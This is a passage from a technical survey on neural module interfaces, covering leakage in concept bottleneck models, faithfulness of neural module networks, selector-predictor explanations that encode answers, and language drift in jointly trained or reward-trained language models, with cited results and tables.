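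In a *concept bottleneck model*, each value at the interface stands for something a person can name, unlike the entries of the vectors that blocks passed on in the previous section. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) turned ordinary image networks into such models by resizing one layer to have one unit per concept. The part before this layer, $g$, predicts concepts such as "bone spur" from an image. The part after it, $f$, receives only the concepts and predicts the answer, such as how severe a patient's arthritis is. Researchers can train the same architecture with or without gradients crossing the interface, which allows an unusually clean comparison.

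### Three ways to train one model

Each training example has an image $x$, concept labels $c$ supplied by people, and the correct answer $y$. Let $L_C$ be the error of the predicted concepts and $L_Y$ the error of the final answer. Koh and colleagues compared three procedures:

$$\text{independent:}\quad \min_g \sum L_C(g(x), c) \quad \text{and} \quad \min_f \sum L_Y(f(c), y)$$

$$\text{sequential:}\quad \min_g \sum L_C(g(x), c), \quad \text{then} \quad \min_f \sum L_Y(f(g(x)), y)$$

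$$\text{joint:}\quad \min_{f,\,g} \sum \big[\, L_Y(f(g(x)), y) + \lambda\, L_C(g(x), c) \,\big]$$

In sequential training, $f$ learns from the predictions of a finished $g$. This is gradient isolation, with the concept labels as local targets. In independent training, $f$ learns from the human labels and receives the predictions of $g$ only once the model is in use. Both procedures produce the same $g$, so any difference between the two models comes from $f$'s training data. We have to compare sequential with joint training to see the effect of the gradient.

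The weight $\lambda$ sets how strongly joint training penalizes concept predictions that differ from their labels. The two-parameter example with $b$ fixed at 3 used $\lambda = 1$, which left $h$ close to 2, the value that minimizes the final loss. For other weights, $h$ settles at $(18 + 1.5\lambda)/(9 + \lambda)$. This is 1.74 for $\lambda = 10$ and 1.54 for $\lambda = 100$, close to the local target of 1.5. Joint training approaches standard end-to-end training as $\lambda$ approaches zero, and sequential training as $\lambda$ grows.

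### Accuracy

Koh and colleagues tried the procedures on two tasks. One was to grade arthritis from 0 to 3 in 36,369 knee x-rays, using ten concepts that radiologists assess. The other was to identify which of 200 bird species appeared in each of 11,788 photographs, using 112 yes-or-no concepts such as wing colour. The table gives the errors on test images, with root mean square error of the grade used for the x-rays.

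| Training | X-ray grade | Bird species | Bird concepts | Bird species, shifted backgrounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% | 3.4% | 48.2% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% | 3.4% | 49.6% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% | 3.1% | 48.2% |
| Standard network | 0.441 | 17.5% | 9.3% | 62.7% |

On the x-rays, blocking the gradient did not increase error. The sequential and joint models performed equally well, slightly better than the standard network, and the independent model matched the standard network. On the birds, the sequential model's error rate was 4.4 percentage points higher than the joint model's.

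The column for bird concepts shows that concept labels make the interface accurate whether or not gradients cross it. The standard network had no concept units, so Koh and colleagues trained linear classifiers to extract the concepts from its hidden layers. These classifiers made about three times as many errors as the bottleneck models.

The models were also tested on shifted backgrounds, using images of birds cut out and pasted into new scenes. Each species had the same kind of background throughout training, and the backgrounds were shuffled for the test. The standard network had relied on the scenery and made the most errors. The bottleneck models relied on it less, because a concept such as a black wing belongs to many species and so appeared against many backgrounds. The joint and independent models both had an error rate of 48.2%, so this gain came from the bottleneck and not from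 training the parts separately.

*Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger accuracy gap between joint and independent training on the same birds. The joint model named 70.8% of species correctly and the independent model 63.9%, although both predicted 95.6% of the concepts correctly. The joint model was also more accurate by 2.4 points on a set of animal photographs and by half a point on a set of everyday objects, again with equal concept accuracy. Since the joint model classified images more accurately without predicting the concepts any better, information other than the concepts is probably passing through the interface.

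### Corrections by hand

An *intervention* replaces a predicted concept with a value that a person supplies. For example, a radiologist might notice that the model has labelled a flaw in the image as a bone spur, and correct that value. Koh and colleagues simulated interventions by replacing predicted concepts with their true labels. On the x-rays, correcting two of the ten concepts lowered the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3.

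The independent model did best when all ten concepts were corrected. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) measured an error of 0.16 when its $f$ received the true concepts, against 0.44 with the predicted ones. The independent model's $f$ had learned from true concept labels, while in the other two models $f$ had adapted to the predictions of $g$, including their typical errors. Blocked gradients do not explain the independent model's advantage over the sequential one, because $g$ is the same in both.

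Letting the gradient through can nevertheless spoil interventions. When Koh and colleagues trained a joint x-ray model with $\lambda = 0.01$ instead of 1, giving it the true concepts slightly increased its error, because the interface values that $f$ was trained on had moved too far from their labels.

On the birds, interventions did not help the ordinary joint model either. This may be partly because its $f$ received unbounded scores instead of probabilities, so anyone correcting a concept had to choose an arbitrary high or low score. Corrections worked better on a joint model whose $f$ received probabilities, but its error without them rose from 19.9% to 22.4%. Koh and colleagues suspect that probabilities make training harder. Another possibility is that unbounded scores leave more room for information that does not belong to the concept.

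### How a correct concept can carry too much

Suppose that two species, A and B, both have red wings. $g$ predicts "red wing" with a probability of 0.95 for photographs of A and 0.65 for photographs of B. Both values round to "yes", which is correct. But $f$ can separate the species with a threshold of 0.8, even though having red wings does not distinguish them. A person who reads "red wing: yes" is correctly informed about the bird but can't see that the answer depended on the exact probability. If that person confirms the concept for a bird of species B by changing 0.65 to 1, the answer changes from B to A.

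This is *leakage*. *Mutual information*, written $I$, gives a precise definition. It measures how much knowing one quantity reduces our uncertainty about another. If $C_i$ is the true label of a concept, $\hat{C}_i$ the value at the interface and $Y$ the answer, the concept leaks information about the task when

$$I(\hat{C}_i; Y) > I(C_i; Y)$$

If species A and B are equally common, the true label "red wing" provides 0 bits about the species, while the predicted value provides 1 bit, which is enough to identify it. A predicted value can also leak information about another concept, $C_j$, when $I(\hat{C}_i; C_j) > I(C_i; C_j)$.

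Margeloiu and colleagues demonstrated leakage in joint training by giving the x-ray model only one concept at a time. For comparison, they trained a predictor that received the true value of that concept and nothing else. Averaged over the ten concepts, its error was 0.69. The independent model came close to this with 0.68, but the joint model reached 0.47. With a single concept it was almost as good as with all ten, when its error was 0.42. The gradient from the final task had turned one "concept" into a channel for whatever else helped to grade the x-ray. (Jointly trained selectors can go further and invent codes of their own, as the next section describes.)

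Margeloiu and colleagues judged that the sequential model also stayed close to the comparison predictor. However, its average error was 0.64, and it matched or beat the comparison predictor on all ten concepts, which suggests that a little extra information was getting through.

Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) demonstrated such leakage in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*. They removed every 4 and 5 from a set of handwritten digits, then trained $g$ to predict only two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5". They froze $g$ and trained $f$ to tell odd digits from even ones using $g$'s two outputs. The correct label was "no" for both concepts on every image, so $f$ should have been right half the time. It was right 69% of the time, although no gradient from the odd-or-even task had reached $g$.

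This happens because the probability of "is a 4" depends on how far an image lies from the boundary between 4s and everything else. A 9 might get 0.01 and a 0 might get 0.0001. Both mean "no", but together the two probabilities partly reproduce how the images are arranged, which $f$ can use. Blocking the gradient removes the pressure to put extra information into the concepts, but the probabilities still carry this information.

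### Rounding the values

One remedy is to pass on only "yes" or "no" for each concept instead of a probability. *Towards Learning to Explain with Concept Bottleneck Models* (Lockhart, Marchesotti and colleagues, 2022) tested this on artificial data in which the concept was easy to predict but irrelevant to the answer. The model was right 86% of the time when it received probabilities. Rounding them to "yes" or "no" reduced this to 49.5%, as it should when the concept is irrelevant.

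Rounding also discards genuine uncertainty about the concept. Lockhart and colleagues built a second dataset in which the concept could not be determined for any example of one class, so uncertainty about it helped predict the class. Accuracy fell from 99.7% with probabilities to 51.9% with rounded values. It recovered to 95.2% when they ran $g$ many times with random units switched off, rounded each prediction and passed on the average. On the irrelevant concept, accuracy stayed at chance with this method, so in these small tests it kept the useful uncertainty and removed the leakage.

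Even rounded values can carry a lot of information if there are enough of them. Mahinpei and colleagues divided the space of digit images with random planes and treated the side of each plane on which an image fell as a concept, though these concepts had no meaning to a person. The true yes-or-no values of 100 such concepts were enough to tell odd digits from even ones with 78% accuracy, and using the predicted probabilities raised this to 92%. The 78% is not leakage under the definition above, because the true values themselves contain the information. But it shows that a long list of concepts can describe most of an image whatever its entries are called, so the accuracy of $f$ is weak evidence that the named concepts matter to the task.

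Training the concept predictor alone also does not guarantee that it predicts a concept from the relevant part of the image. Margeloiu and colleagues used several methods that highlight the pixels a prediction depends on. For "wing pattern", these methods highlighted the entire bird, as much in the independent model as in the joint one. This may be partly because Koh and colleagues had given all birds of a species the same labels, so anything that identifies the species also predicts its wing pattern. Margeloiu and colleagues caution that the highlighting methods may also be poorly suited to these models.

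### Measuring leakage

High concept accuracy does not rule out leakage, since 0.65 and 0.95 count as equally correct. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, therefore turned the definition into a score. For concept $i$,

$$\text{CTL}_i = \max\!\left(0,\ \frac{I(\hat{C}_i; Y) - I(C_i; Y)}{H(Y)}\right)$$

where $H(Y)$ is the total uncertainty about the answer. The score, called concepts-task leakage, runs from 0 to 1, and the concept "red wing" in the example above would score 1. A companion score measures how much more the predicted concepts reveal about one another than the true labels do. Parisini and colleagues estimate both from how closely the values of similar examples cluster.

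They compared pairs of models that scored alike on ordinary tests. In one pair, trained jointly on computer-generated pictures of coloured shapes, both models predicted every concept and every answer correctly. They differed only in $\lambda$, which was 0.1 for one and 0.01 for the other. When the researchers intervened by replacing the predicted concepts with the true ones, the model with $\lambda = 0.1$ remained perfect, but the accuracy of the model with $\lambda = 0.01$ fell to about 33%. The researchers could also identify the 0.01 model from the leakage scores, without any interventions. Across eight datasets, the correlation between the task score and the accuracy lost through interventions ranged from 0.49 to 0.84.

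The scores also helped identify causes of leakage. Leakage fell as $\lambda$ rose, but it levelled off above zero, and very large values of $\lambda$ harmed training. Leakage was higher when $f$ received unbounded scores instead of probabilities. It was also higher in 14 of 15 comparisons when the researchers removed concepts the task needed, and in 7 of 9 when $f$ was too simple to compute the answer from the concepts. In the last two cases, a model can reach high accuracy only by leaking the missing information or computation through the interface. Independently trained models with rounded values scored close to zero throughout.

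Parisini and colleagues did not score sequential models but state, citing Mahinpei and colleagues, that these models leak about as much as joint models. In the one-concept x-ray test, however, sequential training lowered the average error by 0.05 compared with the true concept, while joint training lowered it by 0.22. Blocking the gradient therefore seems to reduce leakage considerably but not eliminate it.

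Galliamov and colleagues tried to reduce leakage without blocking the gradient. They kept joint training but penalized the information that the concepts carry about the image and rewarded the information they carry about the answer. On the birds, accuracy rose from 70.8% to 72.7%, and average accuracy over a series of interventions rose from 54% to about 65%. Their leakage score fell from 4.7 to 2.0, but this is weaker evidence because the score is an older one that covers only what concepts reveal about one another, and Parisini and colleagues found that it can be high even for models with no leakage. Rewarding information about the answer could also leave leakage about the task in place.

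### The case for allowing some leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga (2026) argues in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* that trying to eliminate leakage makes these models useless in practice. A list of concepts is *complete* if the image adds nothing about the answer once we know the labels, or $I(Y; X \mid C) = 0$. Real lists seldom meet this condition, because labels are expensive and nobody can foresee every concept a task will need. For example, an animal classifier without the concept "scales" will struggle to recognise reptiles. These gaps harm independent training most, because $f$ learns only from the labels.

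Espinosa Zarlenga kept only 22 of the 112 bird concepts. The independent model then named 47.6% of species correctly, while a *hybrid* model, which passes 500 unlabelled values to $f$ alongside the 22 concepts, reached 73.3%. The hybrid model recognised the concepts almost as well as the independent model, scoring 93.7 against 93.9, where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. Replacing predicted concepts with the true ones also raised accuracy, and after several such corrections the hybrid model was more accurate than the independent model with all of its concepts corrected.

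Unlabelled values alone did not produce this result. Large hybrid models trained in the usual joint way hardly responded to corrections. The successful one had an additional loss,

$$L_{\text{int}} = L_Y(f(c, z), y)$$

which trains $f$ to answer correctly when the true labels $c$ replace all the predicted concepts and the unlabelled values $z$ stay as they are. This extends the recipe for $f$ in independent training to a model with a second channel. As in the experiments of Koh and colleagues, a model responds well to true concepts if its $f$ has practised on them.

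Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage *benign* if it meets two conditions. *Sufficiency* requires $z$ to contain all the information about the answer that is in the image but missing from the labels. *Localisation* requires each concept's contribution to the answer to stay in the value that a person would change, rather than spread over $z$. The hope is that people can then correct the concepts without destroying the other information in $z$.

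### Is a leaky model still readable?

The main objection is that a person can no longer trace the answer to the concepts. Parisini and colleagues give the example of a model that recommends cancer treatment from a local biopsy. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which is not one of the model's concepts. If the model encodes signs of spread in the value for "tumour grade", a doctor who corrects the grade also changes this hidden information, with effects unrelated to the grade.

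Espinosa Zarlenga replies that critics rarely say what they mean by "interpretable", and that well-trained leaky models do well on the usual measures. One test compared which inputs $f$ weighted most heavily for each species. The independent and hybrid models shared an average of 4.31 of their top five inputs, even though the hybrid had 522 inputs. Two independent models trained from different random starts shared 4.45. When the hybrid was trained without the additional loss, its overlap with the independent model fell to 2.01.

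This shows that the hybrid model uses the named concepts in a familiar way, but not how much of the answer depends on them, because five hundred small weights can together outweigh five large ones. The hybrid was right on at least a quarter of the photographs where the independent model was wrong, and the unlabelled values are the most likely reason.

Espinosa Zarlenga also argues that when the list is incomplete, no concept model can fully explain its predictions, so the more accurate one is preferable. But explaining the subject is different from explaining the model's answer. An independent model with rounded values and a short list gives a poor account of birds but a full account of its own answer, because only the listed concepts went into it. If the list leaves out the spread of a cancer, a doctor can see that such a model ignored it, but cannot tell whether a hybrid model did. The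 hybrid model is clearly better for someone who wants good answers and the chance to improve them, but not for someone who has to check the grounds of a decision.

A good response to corrections also doesn't prove that the concepts are readable. In another of Espinosa Zarlenga's experiments, a network trained with $L_{\text{int}}$ but without any concept loss responded well to corrections, although its concept units matched the concepts with a score of only 81. Parisini and colleagues describe a related problem in models that store two vectors per concept, one for "present" and one for "absent". An intervention selects the correct vector. If training includes interventions, the model can learn to put more information about the answer into that vector, so the correction improves the answer partly by selecting a more informative vector. They found this effect in two of five datasets.

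Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) proved in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models* that the two conditions for benign leakage do not make corrections safe. Espinosa Zarlenga, a co-author, had already acknowledged that the response to corrections depends on $f$ as well as on the values it receives. As a contrived example, suppose the answer is whether a bird has red wings, and $z$ is 1 on exactly those photographs where $g$ gets this wrong. If $f$ reverses the concept whenever $z = 1$, every answer is right. But when a person corrects a wrong concept, $z$ is still 1, so $f$ reverses the corrected value and the answer becomes wrong. This system meets both conditions exactly, as long as errors are equally common with and without red wings.

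The problem also occurs in trained models. $L_{\text{int}}$ prepares $f$ for the case where people have corrected every concept, but they usually correct only a few. Verghese and colleagues trained hybrid models on 80 lists of 50 bird concepts and corrected the concepts in 512 random orders. With $L_{\text{int}}$, correcting all 50 concepts lowered the average loss, but in 91.2% of the orders the loss rose above its starting value along the way. These increases were mostly small. The largest in each model averaged 0.0054, whereas correcting all the concepts raised the loss by 0.0198 in models trained without $L_{\text{int}}$.

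To fix this, they add a penalty whenever correcting one more concept raises the loss. They place a stop-gradient on the predicted concepts, so training has to lower the penalty by adjusting $f$ and $z$ rather than by distorting the concepts. A gradient still flows back through $z$, which is one of several ways gradients can bypass a block between modules. The stop-gradient protects the meaning of the concepts only from the penalty, since the main task's gradient still passes through. The penalty reduced the share of harmful orders to 51.4% and the average largest increase to 0.0004, while accuracy stayed at about 78%.

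Corrections did harm more often when the list left more of the task unexplained. Designers can check for such gaps before training $g$. Parisini and colleagues recommend training several versions of $f$ on the true labels, starting with a linear one. If even the most flexible version is not accurate enough, the list is probably incomplete. If no further labels are available, they conclude that the task is unsuited to a concept-based model. Espinosa Zarlenga would instead add unlabelled values and accept the leakage.

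## Does a module trained end to end still do the job its name suggests?

A module trained end to end often does not do the job its name suggests. Designers name a module "find", for example, because they intend it to find things, but end-to-end training adjusts the module only to improve the final answer. The module may take over part of its neighbour's job, or pass on a code that only its neighbour can use, without reducing accuracy. Researchers have measured this at three kinds of interface that people tend to read as explanations: the intermediate results of a program, the highlighted parts of an input, and sentences that one model writes for another.

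### Modules that find, filter and count

A *neural module network* turns a question or statement into a small program and runs it with learned modules. Subramanian, Bogin and colleagues (2020), in *Obtaining Faithful Interpretations from Compositional Neural Networks*, tested such networks on NLVR2, a set of sentences that are true or false of a pair of photographs. The program for "all the dogs are black" compares two counts:

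$$\text{equal}\big(\text{count}(\text{find[dogs]}),\ \text{count}(\text{filter[black]}(\text{find[dogs]}))\big)$$

An object detector first proposes boxes around objects in the photographs. The "find" module gives each box a probability of containing a dog, "filter" should keep only the boxes with black dogs, and "count" turns the probabilities into a number. A person can inspect the result of each step.

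Suppose there are three dogs, two of them black, and the program has to count the black ones. "Find" should mark three boxes and "filter" should keep two. But if "find" marks only the two black dogs and "filter" changes nothing, the count is still 2 and the loss is the same, so no gradient corrects the mistake. "Find" can do this even though its instruction is only "dogs", because modern language encoders mix information about the surrounding words into each word's vector. In one trained network, "find" also did the job of "filter" in this way and missed a dog, yet the final answer was right.

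Subramanian and colleagues call a network *module-wise faithful* if each module's output is what a person would expect from its name. To measure this, they drew the correct boxes for every step of 536 examples and compared them with the boxes the module gave a probability above 0.5. The score is an average F1, which combines the share of marked boxes that are correct with the share of correct boxes that the module marked. The highest possible score was 0.89, because the object detector sometimes proposed no suitable box. All the networks received correct programs, so any errors came from the modules.

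| Network | Accuracy | Faithfulness, all modules | Faithfulness, "find" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flexible count module | 71.2% | 0.11 | 0.12 |
| Count module that adds up probabilities | 68.4% | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| Count module that also allows for overlapping boxes | 69.6% | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| The same, with other words hidden from each module | 67.3% | 0.33 | 0.38 |
| The same, with labelled boxes in pretraining | 69.6% | 0.36 | 0.39 |
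| The same, with both | 68.7% | 0.47 | 0.52 |

The most accurate of these networks was also the least faithful. Its count module had access to the visual features of the boxes, so it could do the finding and filtering itself. In one example it correctly counted three objects even though the probabilities from "find" were meaningless.

The simplest count module adds up the probabilities. It has no parameters, so the network can reduce the error only by marking better boxes. If the count is too high, for example, the gradient lowers the probabilities. In the two-parameter example of the first section, using this module is like fixing $b$ at 1, so that only $h = 6$ gives the right answer. Faithfulness more than doubled without any labelled boxes. So a gradient that crosses the interface can teach a module its intended job if the next module cannot compensate for its mistakes. But adding up probabilities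 is a crude way to count, since twenty boxes at 5% each add up to one object. The third design in the table corrects for this with fewer than 300 parameters and recovers some of the accuracy.

Labelled boxes gave "find" and "filter" a local target, but only during pretraining on a different set of questions. Hiding the other words prevented "find" from reading "black" when its instruction was "dogs". Together these changes raised faithfulness to 0.47, well below 0.89. Results varied widely by object, with "find" scoring 0.71 on dogs but 0.05 on safety pins.

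### Local targets in text

The same group ran a similar test on DROP, a set of questions about passages of text that require steps such as sorting and subtracting. Here each module spreads a probability of 1 over the words of the passage. If $S$ is the set of passages of text that the module should select, its score is

$$-\sum_{s \in S} \log \sum_{j \in s} p_j$$

where $p_j$ is the probability on word $j$, so lower is better. With training on questions, answers and some programs, the network scored 11.2. When the researchers added targets for the outputs of some modules, this improved to 6.5, and answer quality rose slightly, from 65.3 to 65.7.

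Simple rules generated these targets, which covered only the modules that look up numbers and dates. Yet the score of "find", which had no targets, improved from 13.7 to 7.6, and that of "filter", which also had none, improved from 16.9 to 10.7. Both pass their results to the supervised modules, so gradients from the local losses probably reached them, which strict isolation would have prevented.

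The choice of modules also affects whether each one does the job its name suggests. If a program for finding the longest touchdown has no step that picks the largest number, "find" must return only the longest touchdown rather than every touchdown. Removing the sorting and comparison modules worsened the faithfulness score, where lower is better, from 6.5 to 8.4. In networks trained without any programs, adding a module that could read the answer directly from the text raised answer quality from 60.8 to 63.5 but worsened faithfulness from 6.9 to 9.5.

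If modules do what their names suggest, they should work in new combinations. On DROP, Subramanian and colleagues trained a network on questions about maxima and "greater than", then tested it on minima and "less than". It scored 32.3 when trained without module targets and 78.3 when trained with them. On NLVR2, however, more faithful networks did no better on new kinds of programs, and the least faithful one tended to do best.

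*Neuro-Symbolic VQA* (Berlot-Attwell, 2021), a review of systems that answer questions about images, describes making modules more faithful as a trade-off. Designers can simplify the modules, which limits what they can learn, or supervise their outputs, which requires more labels. The review also discusses an experiment by other researchers in which modules that passed large arrays to one another failed on new combinations of familiar steps, even when given correct programs. Modules that passed only vectors succeeded on almost all of these combinations. The narrower interface may not be the whole reason, because, as Berlot-Attwell points out, the vector modules also shared weights and each had access to the image.

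### A single pixel that gives away the digit

Another common kind of explanation marks the parts of an input that matter. A *selector* picks a few features, such as pixels or words, and a *predictor* has to answer from those alone. Several popular methods train the two jointly to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\log q_{\text{pred}}(y \mid m(x, s)) - \lambda R(s)\big]$$

Here $s$ is the selection, $m(x, s)$ is the input with everything else blanked out, and $R(s)$ is a penalty for selecting too much. The selection seems safe to trust, since the predictor receives no other part of the input.

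*Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) showed that a selector can encode the answer in its choice of pixels. The paper used L2X, which trains a selector and a predictor together, to select a single pixel from each image of a handwritten digit, and the predictor named 96.0% of the digits correctly. The brightness of one pixel cannot identify a digit, but the selector sees the entire image, so it can recognise the digit and pick a pixel whose position stands for it. The predictor only has to learn which positions stand for which digits. Choosing one of an image's 784 pixels can convey up to 9.6 bits of information, more than the 3.3 bits needed to name one of ten digits.

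When a module that selects features is trained jointly with one that predicts the class from them, the training objective provably favours encoding the class in the position of the selected feature. Each additional feature incurs a penalty, but the choice of position does not. If the input fully determines the class and there are at least as many features as classes, the best joint solution therefore selects at most one feature per example. When the class is uncertain, the selection can also encode the class probabilities.

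Joint training can also hide a feature that determines which other features matter. Suppose that a blood test shows whether a patient's chest pain comes from the heart. If the pain comes from the heart, a heart scan best predicts the outcome. Otherwise, a chest x-ray does. A selector that picks either the scan or the x-ray can leave out the blood test, because its choice reveals the test result to the predictor. A doctor who reads the selected features as an explanation would not learn that the test mattered.

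Jethani and colleagues detect such codes with EVAL-X, a separate predictor trained on random selections that keep each feature with probability one half. EVAL-X learns to predict the answer from any set of features, but it cannot learn a particular selector's code. Their remedy, REAL-X, trains the system's own predictor in the same way, then trains the selector to choose features from which that predictor can predict the answer. The table shows accuracy on the digits.

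| Method | Accuracy with its own predictor | Accuracy with EVAL-X |
|---|---|---|
| L2X (joint, one pixel) | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE (joint) | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| BASE-X (joint) | 92.8% | 56.9% |
| REAL-X (separate predictor) | 93.8% | 86.7% |

L2X falls to about the level of guessing. BASE-X is the most useful comparison, because it uses the same optimisation method as REAL-X but trains the predictor jointly. The gap of almost 30 points between them therefore comes from how the predictor learned. EVAL-X somewhat favours REAL-X, because it is trained the same way as REAL-X's predictor. REAL-X also did best when two radiologists ranked all four methods' selections on 50 chest x-rays by whether they contained enough information to diagnose an enlarged heart. Its average rank was 1.08, and the next best method's was 2.29.

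In REAL-X, the gradient of the predictor's error still trains the selector, but the selector's choices no longer affect the predictor's training. A stop-gradient at the interface would instead keep the predictor's error from training the selector, while the predictor could still adapt to the selector's output.

In an experiment with beer reviews, described in *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization*, Liu, Niu and colleagues (2025) trained a selector only to pick about a tenth of each review, with no signal from the task. The predictor still learned to classify its training reviews from these fragments with about 95% accuracy. A predictor trained on full reviews was only about 58% accurate on the same fragments, so they contained little real evidence. The 95% accuracy did not carry over to new reviews, which suggests that the first predictor had mostly memorised accidental patterns. In joint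 training, the selector learns from such a predictor and may reinforce these patterns. In one hand-picked example, the selected reason for a positive verdict was a full stop. Liu and colleagues keep joint training but add an attacker, which searches for fragments that push the predictor towards a wrong class. The predictor then learns to treat those fragments as uninformative.

### Joint training without the code

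*Hide&Seek* (Ellinson, Mohasel Afshar and Cripps, 2026) also keeps joint training, but changes what the predictor sees in place of the hidden features. The paper traces the problem to replacing them with a fixed value, usually zero. In its example, a café's profit depends on sales of hot drinks when it is cold and iced drinks when it is warm, so temperature always matters. But if the selector hides temperature only on warm days, the predictor can learn that zero means "warm". The explanation then leaves out temperature on every warm day, even though the predictions are as good as before.

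They prove that such a system can leave out the deciding feature at least as often as that feature falls in its most common range of values. With two equally likely ranges, that is at least half the time. In tests on artificial data of this kind, INVASE identified the deciding feature in about 51% of cases and L2X in about 58%.

*Hide&Seek* fills the gaps with random values drawn from the data. For feature $j$, the predictor receives

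$$z_j = m_j x_j + (1 - m_j)\,\hat{x}_j$$

where $x_j$ is the true value, $\hat{x}_j$ is a random draw and $m_j$, between 0 and 1, is the importance that the selector gives to the feature. The predictor can no longer easily tell which features the selector has hidden. Because $m_j$ varies smoothly, ordinary gradients can pass from the predictor to the selector.

In the same tests, *Hide&Seek* and REAL-X both identified the deciding feature 100% of the time in a typical run. *Hide&Seek* took 5 seconds, REAL-X 76 seconds and INVASE 79 minutes. REAL-X is slower than *Hide&Seek* partly because of how it estimates gradients. Its predictor also has to handle any of the $2^d$ possible selections from $d$ features.

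Ellinson and colleagues argue that leakage is impossible if the selector makes yes-or-no choices and the random values fit the features that remain visible. In the working version, the selector makes partial choices and each value is drawn independently, so a predictor could in principle learn to spot implausible combinations. They found no sign of this even when features were strongly correlated, and the deciding feature was identified over 99.4% of the time. Selection overall was less reliable on strongly correlated financial data. When the answer depended on a deciding feature, 28–39% of the features *Hide&Seek* selected were irrelevant. REAL-X had a similar problem.

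### When two models share a language

Sentences might be the safest interface between modules, since anyone can read them. Lee, Cho and Kiela (2019) tested this in *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding* with two translation models, one that translated French into English and another that translated that English into German. Both had first learned from human translations. The researchers then trained them together on image captions to improve only the quality of the German.

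Ordinary gradients can't pass through the choice of a word, so the first model learned from a reward, which was the log-probability that the second model gave to the correct German sentence. This reward carried credit across the interface without a gradient. The table gives BLEU scores, which measure overlap with a human translation.

| Training on captions | English | German |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.18 | 16.30 |
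| Second model only | 27.18 | 22.37 |
| Both models | 12.38 | 24.51 |
| Both, with a reward for matching the image | 14.20 | 26.23 |
| Both, with a reward for fluent English | 23.60 | 27.67 |
| Both, with both rewards | 24.75 | 28.08 |

The German translations improved while the English messages deteriorated, an effect known as *language drift*. One message read "a old teaching black watching on the table table table", yet the second model correctly translated it as a sentence about an older man. In one run the models used "punk" for "child" in 15 of 35 cases, although no training text had connected the two words.

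Freezing the first model prevented drift completely, but the German score was about 2 points lower than with joint training. Joint training with both the fluency and image rewards beat the frozen version by almost 6 points and kept most of the English. The fluency reward came from a language model trained on ordinary English text, and the image reward from a model that matches captions to pictures. Fluency alone was not enough to preserve meaning, because a fluent sentence can describe the wrong scene. With a language model trained only on Wikipedia text, adding the image reward raised the English score from 21.63 to 23.65.

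In *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning*, Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020) repeated the game with an approximate gradient that does pass through the words. Joint training raised the German score by 11.3 points and lowered the English score by 10.2. Limiting the length of the English messages reduced the fall in the English score to 6.0 points. Freezing the first model held back German more than in the earlier version of the game, with an improvement of only 5.3 points.

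Their remedy is to copy the first model, train the copy on the task for a while, and then train the original to imitate the copy's translations. They limit the number of imitation steps so that the original picks up regular patterns more readily than quirks. After many rounds, the German translations had improved by 12.6 points and the English had not gotten worse. When the researchers stopped the cycle and returned to ordinary joint training, the English began to deteriorate sharply.

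They also tried training on human translations alongside the task, with a weight that acts like $\lambda$ in joint concept models. A low weight allowed drift, while a high weight stopped it but left the German score 3.6 points below that of the alternating method. Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020), in *Supervised Seeded Iterated Learning for Interactive Language Learning*, later found that this mixed training can collapse late in training, whereas the alternating method fits human text less well. They combined the two methods to reduce both problems.

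### Drift in models that reason in words

Today's language models often write out their reasoning before they answer. Many of them learn from rewards that depend only on whether the final answer is correct, which leaves the wording of the reasoning free to change. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, define the drift of a model $\pi$ as

$$\mathrm{LD}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_x\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P^{\mathrm{HL}}(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot \mid x)\big)\Big]$$

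where $P^{\mathrm{HL}}$ describes the reasoning and answers that people would write in response to a prompt $x$. The divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is large when the model gives very low probability to something people might well write. They prove that training on the final answer alone puts no limit on drift, while training to imitate example reasoning does.

Sullivan and Koller also prove that any limit on drift lowers the highest reward a model can reach, and conclude that keeping reasoning readable may reduce performance. The proof does not establish this, because their measure of drift covers answers as well as reasoning. Suppose people get a question right 90% of the time. A model that reasons in flawless English and is always right gives no probability to the wrong answers people give the other 10% of the time, so its drift is infinite. Sullivan and Koller argue that a change in how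 answers follow from reasoning is also drift, but such a change need not make the reasoning harder to read.

To test readability more directly, they trained three small models on school mathematics problems, either with rewards for correct answers or by imitation of written solutions. Three independent language models then read part of the reasoning, without the question, and guessed which answer the trained model would give. For two of the trained models, Llama and Gemma, the guesses were less accurate after reward training than after imitation, even when the researchers compared versions of similar accuracy. For the third, Qwen, the guesses were about equally accurate. Qwen could already solve many of the problems and mostly had to learn to stop after its answer, whereas the other two had to learn new behaviour.

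Copies of Llama and Gemma trained with rewards, each from a different random start, were also worse at following one another's reasoning than copies trained by imitation. Each run seems to have changed the model's reasoning in a different way, so the same training does not make one model good at following another's. These models had only 1 to 1.5 billion parameters and were trained on a single dataset, and their reasoning was still far more legible than the worst examples from leading models.

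### What fixes meaning at an interface?

As in the two-parameter example, blocking credit can only preserve an existing meaning. The frozen translator kept writing English because it had already been trained on human translations.

A local objective can give a module's output its intended meaning, and in these experiments it often did so even though other learning signals still passed between modules. The objective has to reward that meaning directly, as the image reward did, rather than just something that usually accompanies it, such as fluency.

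A narrow channel helps only if designers count everything it can carry. A single pixel also carries information in its position, and a yes-or-no concept can leak extra information through its exact probability. What the next module can learn also matters. Adding up probabilities made "find" more faithful because a sum cannot learn a private code.

An independently trained reader removes the benefit of such codes because it never learns them. REAL-X works this way, and the final part of an independently trained concept model makes little use of leaked information for the same reason. The shared readout that made SOLO's blocks decodable similarly made every block use a common code. Designers can also use an independent reader only as a test, as with EVAL-X, which leaves the trained system and its performance unchanged.

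## Can a capability be confined to a module and then removed?

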